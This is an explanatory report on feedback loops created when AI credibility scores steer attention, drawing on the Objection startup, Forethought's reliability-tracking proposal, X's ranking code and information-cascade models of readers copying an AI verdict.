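# Feedback Loops When AI-Assigned Credibility Scores Steer Human Attention

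## What credibility scores are and how they can feed on themselves

A credibility score is a published rating of how reliable a claim, a source or a person is. Such ratings existed before AI. Fact-checking organisations issue verdicts on what politicians say, and the company NewsGuard has rated news sites for nearly a decade. A language model can now do similar work for far more writers than a human staff could cover. Such a system, called an AI scorer, extracts the factual claims from an article, looks for evidence on each and assigns a grade. Readers and editors can use the scores to decide who gets their attention, and software can use them to order news feeds. A feedback loop forms if the scores change what people do and those changes affect later scores.

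### What gets a score, and how the score acts

The narrowest thing to score is a single claim, such as "unemployment fell last year". *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (Parmar, 2026) describes one attempt, an AI service named Objection that was meant to judge claims in the media and whose site then went offline. Scorers can also rate a whole article or post, an outlet, or a person. The broader the target, the more the score relies on inference. A verdict on a claim covers only what someone checked, while a score for a person also applies to claims nobody checked, including ones the person has not made yet. A person's score also lasts longer, because it appears beside their later articles too.

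A score's effect depends on how it reaches people as well as on what it describes. It can appear as a visible label (a credibility indicator), such as the words "likely false" beside a headline. It can also affect ranking. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) proposes scoring each post on X from the context notes that users write and from automated checks against news sources, then using the score to reorder posts. Or the score can act as a filter. Battelle's *How Can You Trust the News?* (2026) reports that NewsGuard AI, a chat service, works from the company's database of 12,000 vetted publishers. A publisher outside the database presumably has little chance of reaching the user.

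A reader who sees a label can still open the article and disagree with the label. A low ranking makes this much less likely, and a filter prevents it, usually without the reader knowing.

### The loop, one step at a time

Take an invented writer, Joan Pryce, who starts a newsletter on energy policy and gets about 80% of her checkable claims right. In the first months an AI scorer checks ten of them. Even if it picks the ten at random and grades each one correctly, luck plays a large part: a writer this accurate has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right and about a 12% chance of getting six or fewer. So two equally reliable writers could easily start out with a 100 and a 60. (With 400 randomly chosen claims each, both would almost certainly land between 74 and 86.)

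Suppose Pryce gets the 60 and the scorer's operator publishes it. A reader who has never heard of her skips the piece. An editor choosing between two freelancers picks the other one. A feed that ranks partly by credibility moves her newsletter down. Over the following months, she gets less attention than she would have with a 100.

That is unfair to her, but it becomes a loop only if the lost attention changes the next score, most obviously by affecting what gets checked. Human fact-checkers tend to focus on prominent people and claims. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, says that when it must choose, it will more often than not cover the claim with the wider reach and the higher-profile claimant. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted how often the fact-checker PolitiFact checked each member of the US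 Congress from 2018 to 2021. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and most received none. Party leaders received roughly two more checks a year than other members after the researchers adjusted for party, media coverage, social media presence and several other factors.

The pattern is weaker for rumours than for politicians. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that fact-checkers had covered only 47% of the narratives it examined around the 2022 US midterm elections. Covered narratives had more posts on average than uncovered ones (14,901 against 9,637), but virality did not strongly predict coverage.

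If an AI scorer follows attention in the same way, errors against Pryce will tend to last longer than errors in her favour. A lucky 100 would bring her more readers and so more checks, and the larger sample would pull her score down towards the 80 she deserves. An unlucky 60 would lose her readers, so few people would check her again and her score would stay at 60.

Attention can also lower a credibility score. Fact-checkers do not examine a random sample of claims or publish every investigation, so their published work leans towards claims they found false or misleading, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out. If a scorer simply counted published verdicts, a writer's score could fall as she became famous, because fact-checkers would check more of her most doubtful statements. A scorer that draws its own sample of a person's past claims, as in the "reliability tracking"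 that Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) propose, would avoid this problem.

A credibility score can also affect later scores in ways other than by steering what gets checked. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the loops in them by where the decision re-enters the system. In one of their shorter examples, a lender approves a loan based on a credit score, and the borrower's score rises after repayment, while someone without a loan gets no such chance to improve. A borrower whom the model rates as risky may be charged a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The table applies their five kinds of loop to Pryce after a low score.

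| Kind of loop | What the score changes | What could happen to Pryce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who is there to score | She gives up the newsletter, and the next round covers only the writers who stayed |
| Individual | The person's actual conduct | She checks her sources harder, or retreats to claims too bland to fail |
| Feature | The visible traits the scorer uses | Fewer sites link to her, and the scorer counts links |
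| Outcome | Whether later claims hold up | Officials stop returning her calls, so she makes more mistakes |
| Model | The data that train the scorer | Nobody checks her later claims, so developers retrain the scorer without them |

Some of these loops are beneficial. Pagan and colleagues found that feedback can reduce a bias as well as preserve or reinforce it, and Forethought hopes people will take more care if they know their record will follow them.

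Scorers could easily have the feature loop built in. Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, suggests that an AI system could vet a news site the way a careful human checker does, by looking at when the site began, how large its staff is and what credentials they have, who links to it, and how it handles corrections. These are sensible checks, but staff and incoming links are partly the product of earlier attention, so a score that includes them rewards that attention a second time. Chua makes a related complaint that approved lists of trusted sites favour old and well-known names over newcomers.

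Chua's own example shows that AI attention can also shift quickly to a newcomer. A one-person site became a key source for chatbots answering questions about the 2026 US elections, apparently because its layout suited machines. *The Washington Post* found errors from the site in chatbot answers. After the newspaper raised the matter, ChatGPT cited the site far less, though Anthropic's models cited it more. In this case, attention led to scrutiny that undid at least part of the site's advantage.

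### Three questions the evidence can answer separately

Early advantages may grow. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage for the tendency of those who are ahead to gain more because they are ahead. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes how this happens in recommendation software: people's behaviour becomes the data that train the algorithm, the algorithm decides what people see, and what they see shapes their behaviour, so small initial differences become large.

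Popularity or ratings can also self-correct, meaning that they later return towards intrinsic appeal, which is how well something does among people who cannot see what others chose. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example. Only 15% of people, left to themselves, would choose option A over option B, but by accident 95% of the first choosers took A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the visible majority, 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. The visible share of A falls to 75%, the group after that chooses A less than half the time, and B eventually takes the lead. A keeps its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Social influence can therefore be strong and easy to detect in an experiment, but still too weak to make a bad start permanent.

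Credibility scores differ from this picture in two ways. First, van de Rijt assumes that people can always reach the unpopular option, which is true when a score is only shown as a label but not when it is used to filter options out. Second, the misleading signal in the example weakens as people depart from it, whereas a score that nobody recalculates stays the same. If a fixed score had the same pull as that first 95% majority, newcomers would keep choosing A 55% of the time indefinitely, and A's advantage would neither grow nor fade.

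People may also herd, following the visible choices of others instead of their own assessment. The extreme case is an information cascade, in which each person rationally copies the public verdict, so later choices reveal nothing new. Imagine that two readers have publicly vouched for Pryce and a third has mild doubts. The third reasons that two opinions outweigh one and vouches for her too. A fourth reader now sees three endorsements, although the last contains no new evidence, and the fifth sees four. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of theory on this problem, which later mathematical work extends to AI scores. It also explains that agreement alone is little evidence of herding, because people who could see one another's underlying evidence would also end up agreeing, but on the right answer.

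People may also stop judging for themselves. This differs from herding, which concerns what people do in public. A private impression is what a person thinks of an item before seeing any score or anyone else's view. The third reader had one but didn't share it. A platform could recover such impressions by asking readers for their opinion before showing them the score, but this wouldn't work if readers saw no point in forming an impression at all. Theory gives some reason to expect that they might not. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in models where forming a private view takes effort, the option of skipping that effort encourages copying.

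The three can occur separately. If a ranking system shows readers only high-scoring writers, early advantages could grow even though every reader judges each article independently. Readers might also all rely on a score without anyone's advantage growing, provided the score is accurate and doesn't change.

### When following a score makes sense

Deferring to a credibility score isn't always harmful. Suppose a scorer is right about 80% of claims and a reader's own impression is right about 65%, with true and false claims equally common and the two sets of errors unrelated. When they disagree, the scorer is right about 68% of the time, so the reader will be right more often by going with the scorer.

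The problem appears in groups. If 1,000 readers voted on independent private impressions, each with that same 65% accuracy, the majority would almost always be right and would catch nearly all of the scorer's mistakes. If all 1,000 defer to the scorer, the group stays at 80% accuracy. Real readers are less independent than this, since people with the same politics or favourite newspaper tend to make the same mistakes, so the loss is smaller than this arithmetic implies and could vanish if errors are strongly shared. Still, what is sensible for one reader conflicts with what is useful to everyone else. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between preservation and correction. Heavy reliance on an AI keeps people's noisy impressions from overturning its verdicts, whether those verdicts are right or wrong.

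Evidence that people follow credibility scores settles little unless we also know how accurate the scorer is, whether readers follow it less where it is less accurate, and whether anyone still sees their disagreement.

### How an AI score differs from a vote count

Much of the research on feedback concerns downloads, likes and star ratings, which combine many people's choices. An AI score differs from these in four ways that might make feedback stronger. These differences are reasons to investigate, but they don't show that AI scores do more harm than likes.

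Unlike votes, an AI credibility score comes from a single source that reaches every reader. In the setting Lu and colleagues study, the system makes one prediction about a news story and shows it to everyone. If 500 commenters then agree that the story is false, they may have each assessed it independently or may all be repeating the system's prediction, and a later reader cannot tell which. Votes can also echo earlier votes, but they begin with several people. A single scorer is easier to audit, though, and correcting one of its errors corrects it for everyone.

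An AI score also looks like an outside assessment, whereas a reader who sees 5,000 likes knows roughly where the number came from and can discount it as popularity. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people each rated 21 political headlines. Among those who saw ChatGPT's assessments, accuracy ratings moved with its labels, while the number of likes, shares and comments shown made no reliable difference across the experiment. However, the engagement figures were simulated and appeared outside any real platform, which may have made them easy to ignore.

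AI scoring also doesn't require consent. A seller on an auction site accepts ratings as a condition of trading there and can leave, but an AI scorer needs only a person's public statements. It can therefore score people who never signed up for anything, may not know they have a score, and have no account from which to reply.

Finally, a scorer may have learned from past prominence, because language models train on text in which well-known people and works appear more often. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures which people language models recognise, describes leading models' disproportionate recall of highly cited work as a known bias. If that familiarity affects judgments of reliability, the scorer would favour a famous writer before checking any claims. However, a model can recognise a name without trusting it, and humans may share the bias. In *When AI Writes,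 Who Gets Cited?* (2026), language models concentrated their citations on a narrow set of papers, but the human experts in the comparison did not seem to cite a broader set.

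## Systems that score people and sources, and proposals for more

Objection, a startup that went live on April 15, 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to attach an AI-made credibility score to named people. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, is an Australian lawyer who led the legal strategy behind the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against the gossip site Gawker. The investor Peter Thiel secretly paid for that suit, and Gawker went bankrupt in 2016. Thiel also invested in Objection, as did the crypto investor Balaji Srinivasan and at least two venture funds. At launch, Objection promised to rule within about three days on whether a given media claim was true, and presented this as a cheap substitute for years in court.

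### How Objection reached a verdict

Filing a case cost at least $2,000, and reports of the highest fee vary from $5,000 to $15,000. According to Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* (2026), a competitor or a stranger with a grudge could file, not just the subject of the article.

Objection then notified the author and invited a reply, while human investigators collected evidence. Some of them were former FBI or CIA agents, but *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire* (Smith, 2026) reports that the investigator's experience depended on the fee. Five language models each assessed the evidence and voted "true", "false" or "insufficient evidence" on the balance of probabilities. Objection's software tallied the votes, and the company published the verdict with the documents and an explanation, even if the author didn't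 reply.

Using five models helps if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, five models that each choose correctly between two answers 80% of the time will have a correct majority about 94% of the time. But Objection's models all worked from the same evidence, so a document the investigator missed was missing for all five. Parmar found an apparent example in Objection's examination of a claim in the British newspaper *The Mirror* that Amazon staff had to keep working around a dead colleague. *The Mirror* had taken the story from an investigative outlet, *The Western Edge*. The evidence list included other publications that had repeated the story, such as *People* magazine, but left out the original report.

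D'Souza defends AI judges partly by citing a University of Chicago study in which a model followed legal precedent more consistently than human judges did. This is weak support for Objection, because the study tested how a model applies the law, while Objection needed models that could work out what had happened.

The treatment of anonymous sources is a more serious problem, because it would bias scores against reporters who rely on them. Objection ranked court filings, emails and transaction records highest as evidence and anonymous sources lowest. D'Souza told Ward-Brennan, in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*, that Objection valued an anonymous source "as low as a rumour", since nobody could replicate the information. Editors who publish such stories normally know who the source is and look for corroboration, but they can't put the name in a public file. D'Souza said journalists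 could upload identifying details to the AI system, which would then vouch for the source. Franz Wild, who edits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, told Smith that sharing such material could endanger sources. A reporter who covers intelligence agencies would therefore tend to score worse than an equally accurate reporter who covers company earnings.

### The Honor Index

Objection planned to combine its judgments into a rating for each journalist, called the Honor Index. D'Souza compared the index to the Michelin Guide and to university league tables.

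Accounts differ on what went into the rating. Ward-Brennan lists four things that would lower it: anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised language. Williamson (2026), in *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists*, mentions truth-telling, corrections and engagement. Most of Ward-Brennan's list concerns style, so a journalist could do well on it while writing falsehoods in neutral language. Oligarch Watch's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* describes a sample scorecard that took points off reporters who didn't take part in investigations of their work. Such a score would partly measure willingness to cooperate with Objection.

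The choice of cases would distort the index further. Joan Pryce, the invented energy writer from the previous section, gets 80% of her claims right, so 400 claims include about 80 errors. Suppose people she has annoyed pay to challenge five of her claims, and four of those turn out to be errors. Even if every verdict were accurate, a simple tally would give her 20%. A writer who had never annoyed anyone able and willing to pay $2,000 for a challenge would have no bad verdicts. Objection hadn't said whether or how it would correct for this.

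The first journalist to face a client's complaint was Gary Baum of *The Hollywood Reporter*. Michael Sackler, an heir to the family behind the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, had paid to contest a 2021 article by Baum. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* reproduces the opening of Baum's account, in which an Objection employee tells him by email that the outcome would affect his Honor Index score. The disputed passage, as Smith describes it, quoted an inequality researcher who said that Sackler was "seeking an identity makeover" through an ethical investment firm. The quote is an interviewee's interpretation of Sackler's motives. It's hard to see what document could prove it true or false, but the ruling was still to count towards a score for Baum's truthfulness.

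### What Objection was for, and what became of it

D'Souza argues that a newspaper can damage a person's reputation in a day, while a court takes years and costs millions. Roush (2026), in *The website putting journalists on trial*, quotes him describing the ideal customer as someone with "low distribution but high wealth". Elon Musk can answer an article on X in front of hundreds of millions of followers, but a rich person without an audience can't. Viet Dinh, formerly the top lawyer at Fox Corporation, supported the project and told SAN that it would provide facts to counter myths (*This startup wants AI to police the media*).

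Critics mostly expect harm even if the verdicts are accurate. In Williamson's report, the defamation lawyer Chris Mattei likens Objection to a protection racket for the powerful. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told SAN that Objection would further burden whistleblowers when local investigative reporting was already in crisis. D'Souza didn't deny that it might deter them, and said it was better to go on the record.

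Critics disagree about whether anyone would care. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that people would take the verdicts seriously. Salon called the project a dud because its rulings bind nobody if journalists refuse to take part, but it also warned that a permanent public score would make reporters hesitate before covering the wealthy. Both could be true, because a reporter may worry that a future employer will look up the score even if few readers do.

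By late April, Oligarch Watch could find only three rulings by Objection, all on cases the company had opened itself. One rejected, with 89% confidence, the conspiracy theory that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is a man. Another found that the podcaster Joe Rogan had not promoted a livestock version of the drug ivermectin for Covid-19. The third concerned abuse at a Christian summer camp in Missouri. The company had not publicly graded any real journalist by then, and later coverage mentions no published grade. By June, Objection spoke of dozens of cases.

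The site came down in late May. D'Souza told Parmar that customers wanted more complex investigations and would pay much more for them, and told Williamson that the platform would return after "significant retooling". At the end of June, a page promising updates was in its place. The platform does not seem to have relaunched by early December 2026.

### Forethought's proposal for reliability tracking

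The research group Forethought wants a tool that would rate public figures without waiting for anyone to complain. In its design, a browser widget shows a person's record and warns readers about people whose past statements have held up badly. The software would work in four steps:

1. It compiles a database of the person's public statements.
2. It samples specific claims, dates them and sorts them into types, such as factual claims, predictions and promises.
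3. A language model scores each claim. It compares factual claims with primary sources and predictions with later events, and asks whether the person kept each promise on time.
4. The software combines the scores into a rating for each type of claim. It may also look for patterns by topic, so that a reader could learn that a chief executive is reliable on finances but habitually overpromises on products.

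Pundits who make bold, wrong predictions face no consequences and make new ones, and politicians can count on voters to forget their promises. Forethought describes this failure of incentives as a breakdown in a feedback loop that healthy societies need, and hopes that an easily visible record of predictions and promises would repair it.

This loop improves conduct only if readers care about the rating and the rating rewards honesty. Forethought lists whether readers will care among its main uncertainties. A simple percentage of correct statements would reward caution instead of honesty, because a pundit could reach 100% by saying only what everyone already knows. Forethought suggests counter-metrics that track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old statements that aged badly. These would help, but the model would have to judge which claims are interesting, and people would learn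 to satisfy that measure too.

For vague claims, Forethought's best guess is to average over the plausible interpretations. Suppose a minister says that a new tax "will hurt small firms". If the model puts 70% weight on a reading that proves true and 30% on one that proves false, the claim scores 0.7. This seems fair for one statement, but it means that someone who is always vague rarely gets a terrible score. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources the tool should trust, so two readers might see different ratings for the same person. That would make people less reliant on a single verdict, but each side could end up with a tool that agreed with it.

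Forethought also worries that scored people with bad records would have reason to attack the tool, and might build rivals to it or sue. Forethought thinks a method open to outside audit is probably essential for trust, and that openness might reduce the legal risk.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on depth, and notes that this makes most sense when many readers share the result. An operator who followed that logic would assess famous people first and thoroughly, while a newcomer like Pryce might have a thin record or none, a difficulty Forethought doesn't discuss. If readers took a missing record as a warning, the tracker would favour people who already had an audience.

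### Keeping score of experts' predictions

People who follow AI forecasting have discussed a narrower idea, a public website for experts' predictions. It would combine records from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold with predictions made in interviews, posts and podcasts. Users could submit predictions, and moderators would check them. The site could list experts without their agreement, so it could include the many influential people who have never used a forecasting platform.

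Predictions are easier to score than most claims if the forecaster gives a probability. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A person who gave an event a 90% chance gets 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Remarks on a podcast rarely include a probability, so moderators would have to pin down what the speaker meant or give a rough judgment and mark it as uncertain. Scores are also hard to compare between people, since someone who forecasts only easy questions can get a better average than someone who takes on harder ones.

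The idea comes with a warning about "deference cascades", in which people rely on one another's track records instead of weighing the question themselves, much as in an information cascade. A possible remedy is to record only "inside views", the conclusions people reach by their own reasoning before adjusting for anyone else's opinion. The site couldn't enforce that rule, and forecasters who want a good record would have a reason to break it, because moving towards a well-informed crowd usually improves a forecast.

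Someone could also earn trust with a long run of accurate predictions and then use that trust to mislead people when the stakes were highest. This is most dangerous if readers rely on only a few top-rated names.

### Account reputation and ranking on X

Platforms can also score people without showing them the result. In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chose posts for its main feed. One component, Tweepcred, calculated a reputation from 0 to 100 for each account with a version of PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. PageRank treats a link as more valuable if it comes from a page that itself has valuable links. On a social network, accounts replace pages, and follows or other interactions replace links. The standard formula for the reputation R of an account u is:

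R(u) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ R(v)/L(v)

Here N is the number of accounts, the sum runs over every account v that links to u, L(v) is the number of accounts v links to, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The software starts every account at the same value and repeats the calculation until the values settle. Leaving d aside, an account with 60 units of reputation that follows 20 others passes 3 units to each of them, while an account with 2 units that follows 200 others passes 0.01 to each.

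This calculation measures standing in the network and doesn't consider whether anyone told the truth. Where a ranking system uses it to decide whose posts to show, it can easily add to cumulative advantage. An account with high standing appears in more feeds and so gains more followers, some of whom also have high standing, which raises its own standing further.

In January 2026 X published code for a new version of its algorithm, in which a model based on its AI system Grok selects the posts. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* reports that X did not disclose the model's training data or the final model, which is probably a specialised version and not the Grok model whose code is public. The release also doesn't appear to include the weights that determine how much each factor counts, and it is unclear how much an account's size affects its reach.

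Someone who has the code but not the weights may be unable to tell which of two posts readers will see. Suppose a ranker predicts how likely a reader is to like a post and to reply to it, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Post A has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 1% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. If both weights are 1, A wins by 0.051 to 0.03. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, B wins by 0.21 to 0.06.

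Either way, the ranker predicts engagement rather than judging reliability. A false post that makes people furious may get a very high score because the ranker correctly predicts that people will reply to it. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that the model learned to favour whatever attracts likes, replies and reposts, and that this helps right-wing populists, whose emotional and insulting posts draw many reactions. Wiedemann infers this from how such models learn, and the statement gives no measurement of the new feed. If posts from well-known accounts attract more likes, the model can also learn to prefer those accounts without any explicit reputation score, and an outsider would have no Tweepcred formula to point to.

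### Who gets scored, and who can answer back

| System | Who or what it scores | Evidence | Who sees the score | Can the scored person contest it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objection's Honor Index (site offline) | Journalists | Verdicts on claims that clients or staff chose, plus features such as anonymous sourcing | Meant for the public | They can submit evidence before a verdict, and may lose points if they don't |
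| Reliability tracking (proposal) | Public figures and organisations | A sample of their past statements | Anyone with the tool | They could inspect the method, but the design has no appeal |
| Record of experts' predictions (proposal) | Influential experts | Forecasts and public remarks, compared with events | Anyone | Moderators check entries, but there is no set appeal |
| Twitter's account reputation (2023 code) | Every account | Links between accounts | Ranking software | No evident route |
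| X's Grok-based ranking (2026 code) | Posts, separately for each reader | Predicted reactions | Ranking software; readers see only the order | No evident route |

Only the two systems that ran on a large platform scored people without showing them their scores. A journalist who dislikes an Objection verdict can read it and publish a reply, as Baum did, but an X user whose posts stop reaching people may not know whether a score is responsible.

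Even a public score may reach readers selectively, because people promote the results that suit them. Freund notes in *Peter Thiel-Backed “Objection” Turns the Gawker Playbook Into an AI Tribunal* that Objection's clients could pay extra to spread favourable findings on social media. SAN's article on Objection carries a badge showing the outlet's NewsGuard score of 100 out of 100, but outlets with poor scores have no reason to display theirs.

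These documents can't show how such scores affect readers. They are launch statements, design sketches, news reports and an assessment of published code, and none includes a test of whether people who saw a verdict trusted the journalist less, read less of the journalist's work or stopped checking claims themselves.

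## Mathematical models of copying and of attention that follows scores

Economists have modelled copying since 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee published one version of the cascade model and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another. Both assume that people are rational and want the right answer, yet a few early choices can still lead everyone else to the wrong one. A newer model adds an AI verdict that every reader sees. Other models describe how attention concentrates on some people.

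### How rational people come to copy one another

The simplest version, which Bikhchandani and colleagues work through in their review, fits a news story that starts out equally likely to be true or false. Readers arrive one at a time, and each forms a private impression with the same chance of being right, say 70%. Their errors are independent. Each reader then publicly calls the story true or false, and later readers see these calls but not the impressions behind them.

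The first reader has only her own impression to go on, so she follows it. Suppose she calls the story true. If the second reader's impression is also "true", he agrees with her. If it is "false", the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. If their calls differ, the third reader is in the same position as the first. If both called the story true, she should do the same whatever her own impression, because the first reader certainly had a "true" impression and the second probably did. That starts an information cascade, and no later call adds any evidence.

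With 70% impressions, the first two calls are both right 59.5% of the time and both wrong 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they split and the process starts again. The crowd therefore ends up right about 75% of the time (59.5 out of 79). For impressions with accuracy p, the general formula is:

P(crowd right) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

That is only five points better than a single reader, and far worse than a large crowd would do by pooling its impressions. The crowd's conclusion also depends heavily on the order in which impressions arrive. If four readers' impressions come in the order true, true, false, false, the crowd settles on "true", but in the reverse order it settles on "false".

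Readers may copy one another even when they have more than two options. A reader who can answer "73% likely" will usually shift her number a little to reflect her own impression, and later readers can infer that impression from her answer. But in Banerjee's model, people choose any point on a line, and only the exact right point earns a reward. Someone who sees another person choose a point has a reason to choose the same one and no reason to choose one nearby, so private hunches stay hidden.

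Adding one more option can even increase the crowd's error. Suppose readers can also answer "unsure", and receive a penalty equal to the square of their answer's distance from the truth, with false as 0, "unsure" as 0.5 and true as 1. A first reader whose impression is 70% likely to be right expects a penalty of 0.3 if she follows it and 0.25 if she answers "unsure". She therefore picks "unsure" whichever way her impression leans, and everyone after her does the same. With five options instead of three, the crowd's typical error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

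### An AI verdict that every reader sees

In August 2026 Lu and colleagues added an AI to this model. It labels the story true or false before anyone comments, and every reader sees the same label.

Their analysis uses log-odds. If something has a probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 85% means odds of about 5.7 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

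A 50% chance has log-odds of 0. A source that is right 60% of the time contributes 0.41, one that is right 70% of the time contributes 0.85, and one that is right 85% of the time contributes 1.73. The contributions of independent pieces of evidence add up, so a reader adds those that favour "true", subtracts those that favour "false", and calls the story true if the total is above zero.

For the first reader, the AI's label contributes L(a), where a is the AI's accuracy, and her own impression contributes L(q), where q is her own accuracy. If the two agree, she has nothing to decide. If they disagree, the total in the AI's direction is L(a) − L(q). This is positive whenever a is greater than q, so she follows the AI against her own impression. If a and q are equal, Lu and colleagues assume that she also follows the AI. The condition for immediate copying, which they call the Gateway, is therefore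 a ≥ q.

The second reader knows that the first would have followed the AI regardless, so he learns nothing from her call. He is in the same position she was in, and he follows the AI too. The same reasoning applies to every later reader. If impressions are 70% accurate and the AI is 85% accurate, the label carries about as much evidence as two impressions (log odds of 1.73 versus 0.85), so every reader copies it even when it is wrong.

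A 60% accurate AI doesn't have this effect. If it labels a story true, the running total starts at 0.41 in favour of "true". If the first reader's impression is also "true", the total rises to 1.25, which no single impression can outweigh, so the crowd locks in. If her impression is "false", the total falls to −0.44 and she calls the story false. The second reader can then go either way. Another "false" impression takes the total to −1.29, and the crowd locks in against the AI, while a "true" impression brings it back to 0.41. From the starting total, the crowd therefore locks in on the AI's label after one impression that agrees with it, but locks in against it only after two in a row that disagree.

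If the AI is right, the first reader agrees with it 70% of the time, and the crowd locks in on the right answer. In another 21% of cases, the first reader disagrees, the second agrees, and the process returns to the start. The chance u that the crowd ends up right is therefore given by u = 0.7 + 0.21u, so u is about 89%. If the AI is wrong, two readers in a row correct it 49% of the time, and the process again returns to the start in 21% of cases. Then u = 0.49 + 0.21u, so u is about 62%.

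### Preserving correct verdicts and correcting wrong ones

In the model, readers who copy a strong AI keep all of its correct verdicts and fix none of its errors. Readers who treat a weak AI as one more piece of evidence keep 89% of its correct verdicts and fix 62% of its errors. Changing the accuracy of a single shared AI never improves both figures. The percentages for a weak AI are the same whether it is 55% or 69% accurate, because either way it is less accurate than a single reader's impression and the crowd goes through the same steps. Higher accuracy within that range only makes the AI right more often.

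The table gives the crowd's overall accuracy with 70% impressions, using the formulas in Lu and colleagues' analysis.

| Accuracy of the AI | Crowd accuracy if everyone follows the AI | Crowd accuracy if readers treat the AI as weaker than their own impression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 78.0% |
| 75% | 75% | 82.0% |
| 85% | 85% | 84.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 87.3% |

The two strategies break even when the AI is about 84.5% accurate, and above that the crowd does better by following the AI. In general, the break-even point is q²/(1 − 2q + 2q²), where q is the accuracy of readers' own impressions, so it rises as those impressions improve. It also rises if a mistake that everyone copies does more harm than a truth that the crowd comes to reject, reaching about 92% if the harm is twice as great.

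When the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, each reader does better by following it but the crowd does worse, so improving the AI can lower the crowd's accuracy. The crowd is right about 80% of the time with a 69% accurate AI, but only 71% of the time with a 71% accurate AI. The drop is this sudden only because every reader in the model has the same accuracy and calculates perfectly. In a real crowd, some readers would start copying before others.

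Copying depends on how accurate readers believe the AI to be, and experiments find that people give its verdicts, on average, less weight than their own impressions. Overtrusting a weak AI does more harm than undertrusting a strong one. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a crowd that overtrusts a 55% accurate AI is right only 55% of the time, compared with about 77% if it treats the same AI as weak evidence. Undertrusting a strong AI only loses the information it could have added.

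Many credibility scores run on a scale instead of giving a yes or no. When Lu and colleagues extend the model to such scores, whether readers copy depends on the individual score. If a score of 80 means an 80% chance that the story is true, readers whose own impressions are right 70% of the time will copy any score of 70 or more, or 30 or less. Between those values, their own impressions still count. A scorer that gives moderate scores when its evidence is moderate would therefore leave room for correction.

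The model deals with one story at a time, but errors would last longer if scores were attached to people. An 85% accurate AI that judges each story afresh gets about 15 in 100 stories wrong, and it may correctly judge the next story by a writer it has misjudged. If the AI instead gives each writer a single label and readers apply it to everything the writer publishes, about 15 in 100 writers have the wrong label on all their work.

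### Why a thousand agreeing readers may add no evidence

Suppose a platform's AI, which is 85% accurate, labels a story false, and 1,000 readers then call it false. If the readers' own impressions are right 70% of the time, they would all have followed the more accurate label whatever their impressions, so the odds that the story is false are still 5.7 to 1.

A newcomer who mistakes the calls for independent judgments will be far too confident. She would multiply the odds by 2.33 (0.7/0.3) for each reader, reaching about 4,800 to 1 after ten readers. Lu and colleagues prove that this excess confidence, measured in log-odds, grows in proportion to the size of the crowd, while the real evidence stays below a fixed limit.

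When the AI is 60% accurate, the crowd adds a little information. If 1,000 readers all agree with the label, their agreement reflects only the first reader's own impression. That impression and the label together make the crowd's answer about 78% likely to be right. If the crowd settles against the label, at least two readers must have trusted their own impressions over it, so disagreement with an AI label is better evidence of independent thought than agreement.

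A platform that showed the count without explaining the label's role in producing it would mislead readers. Lu and colleagues suggest telling readers where the agreement comes from, which is easier if the platform has asked for opinions before showing the label.

### Remedies in simulation

Showing the label later doesn't solve the problem. In one set of simulations, the platform attaches a strong label only after some of its 50 readers have made their judgments. Every later reader follows the label, but if it arrives in the second half of the sequence, the recorded majority still reflects the earlier readers' judgments. The published total can then favor the opposite judgment from the one new readers are making.

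Giving each reader a separate AI verdict works much better than giving all readers the same one. Lu and colleagues simulated this with crowds of 60 readers, where the verdicts had independent errors. In one mixed crowd, 60% of readers gave the AI much less weight than its accuracy warranted, and 40% gave it much more. With an 85% accurate AI, separate verdicts raised this crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% and the share of AI errors it corrected from 19% to 99%. With a 60% accurate AI, the crowd's accuracy rose from 77% to 88%.

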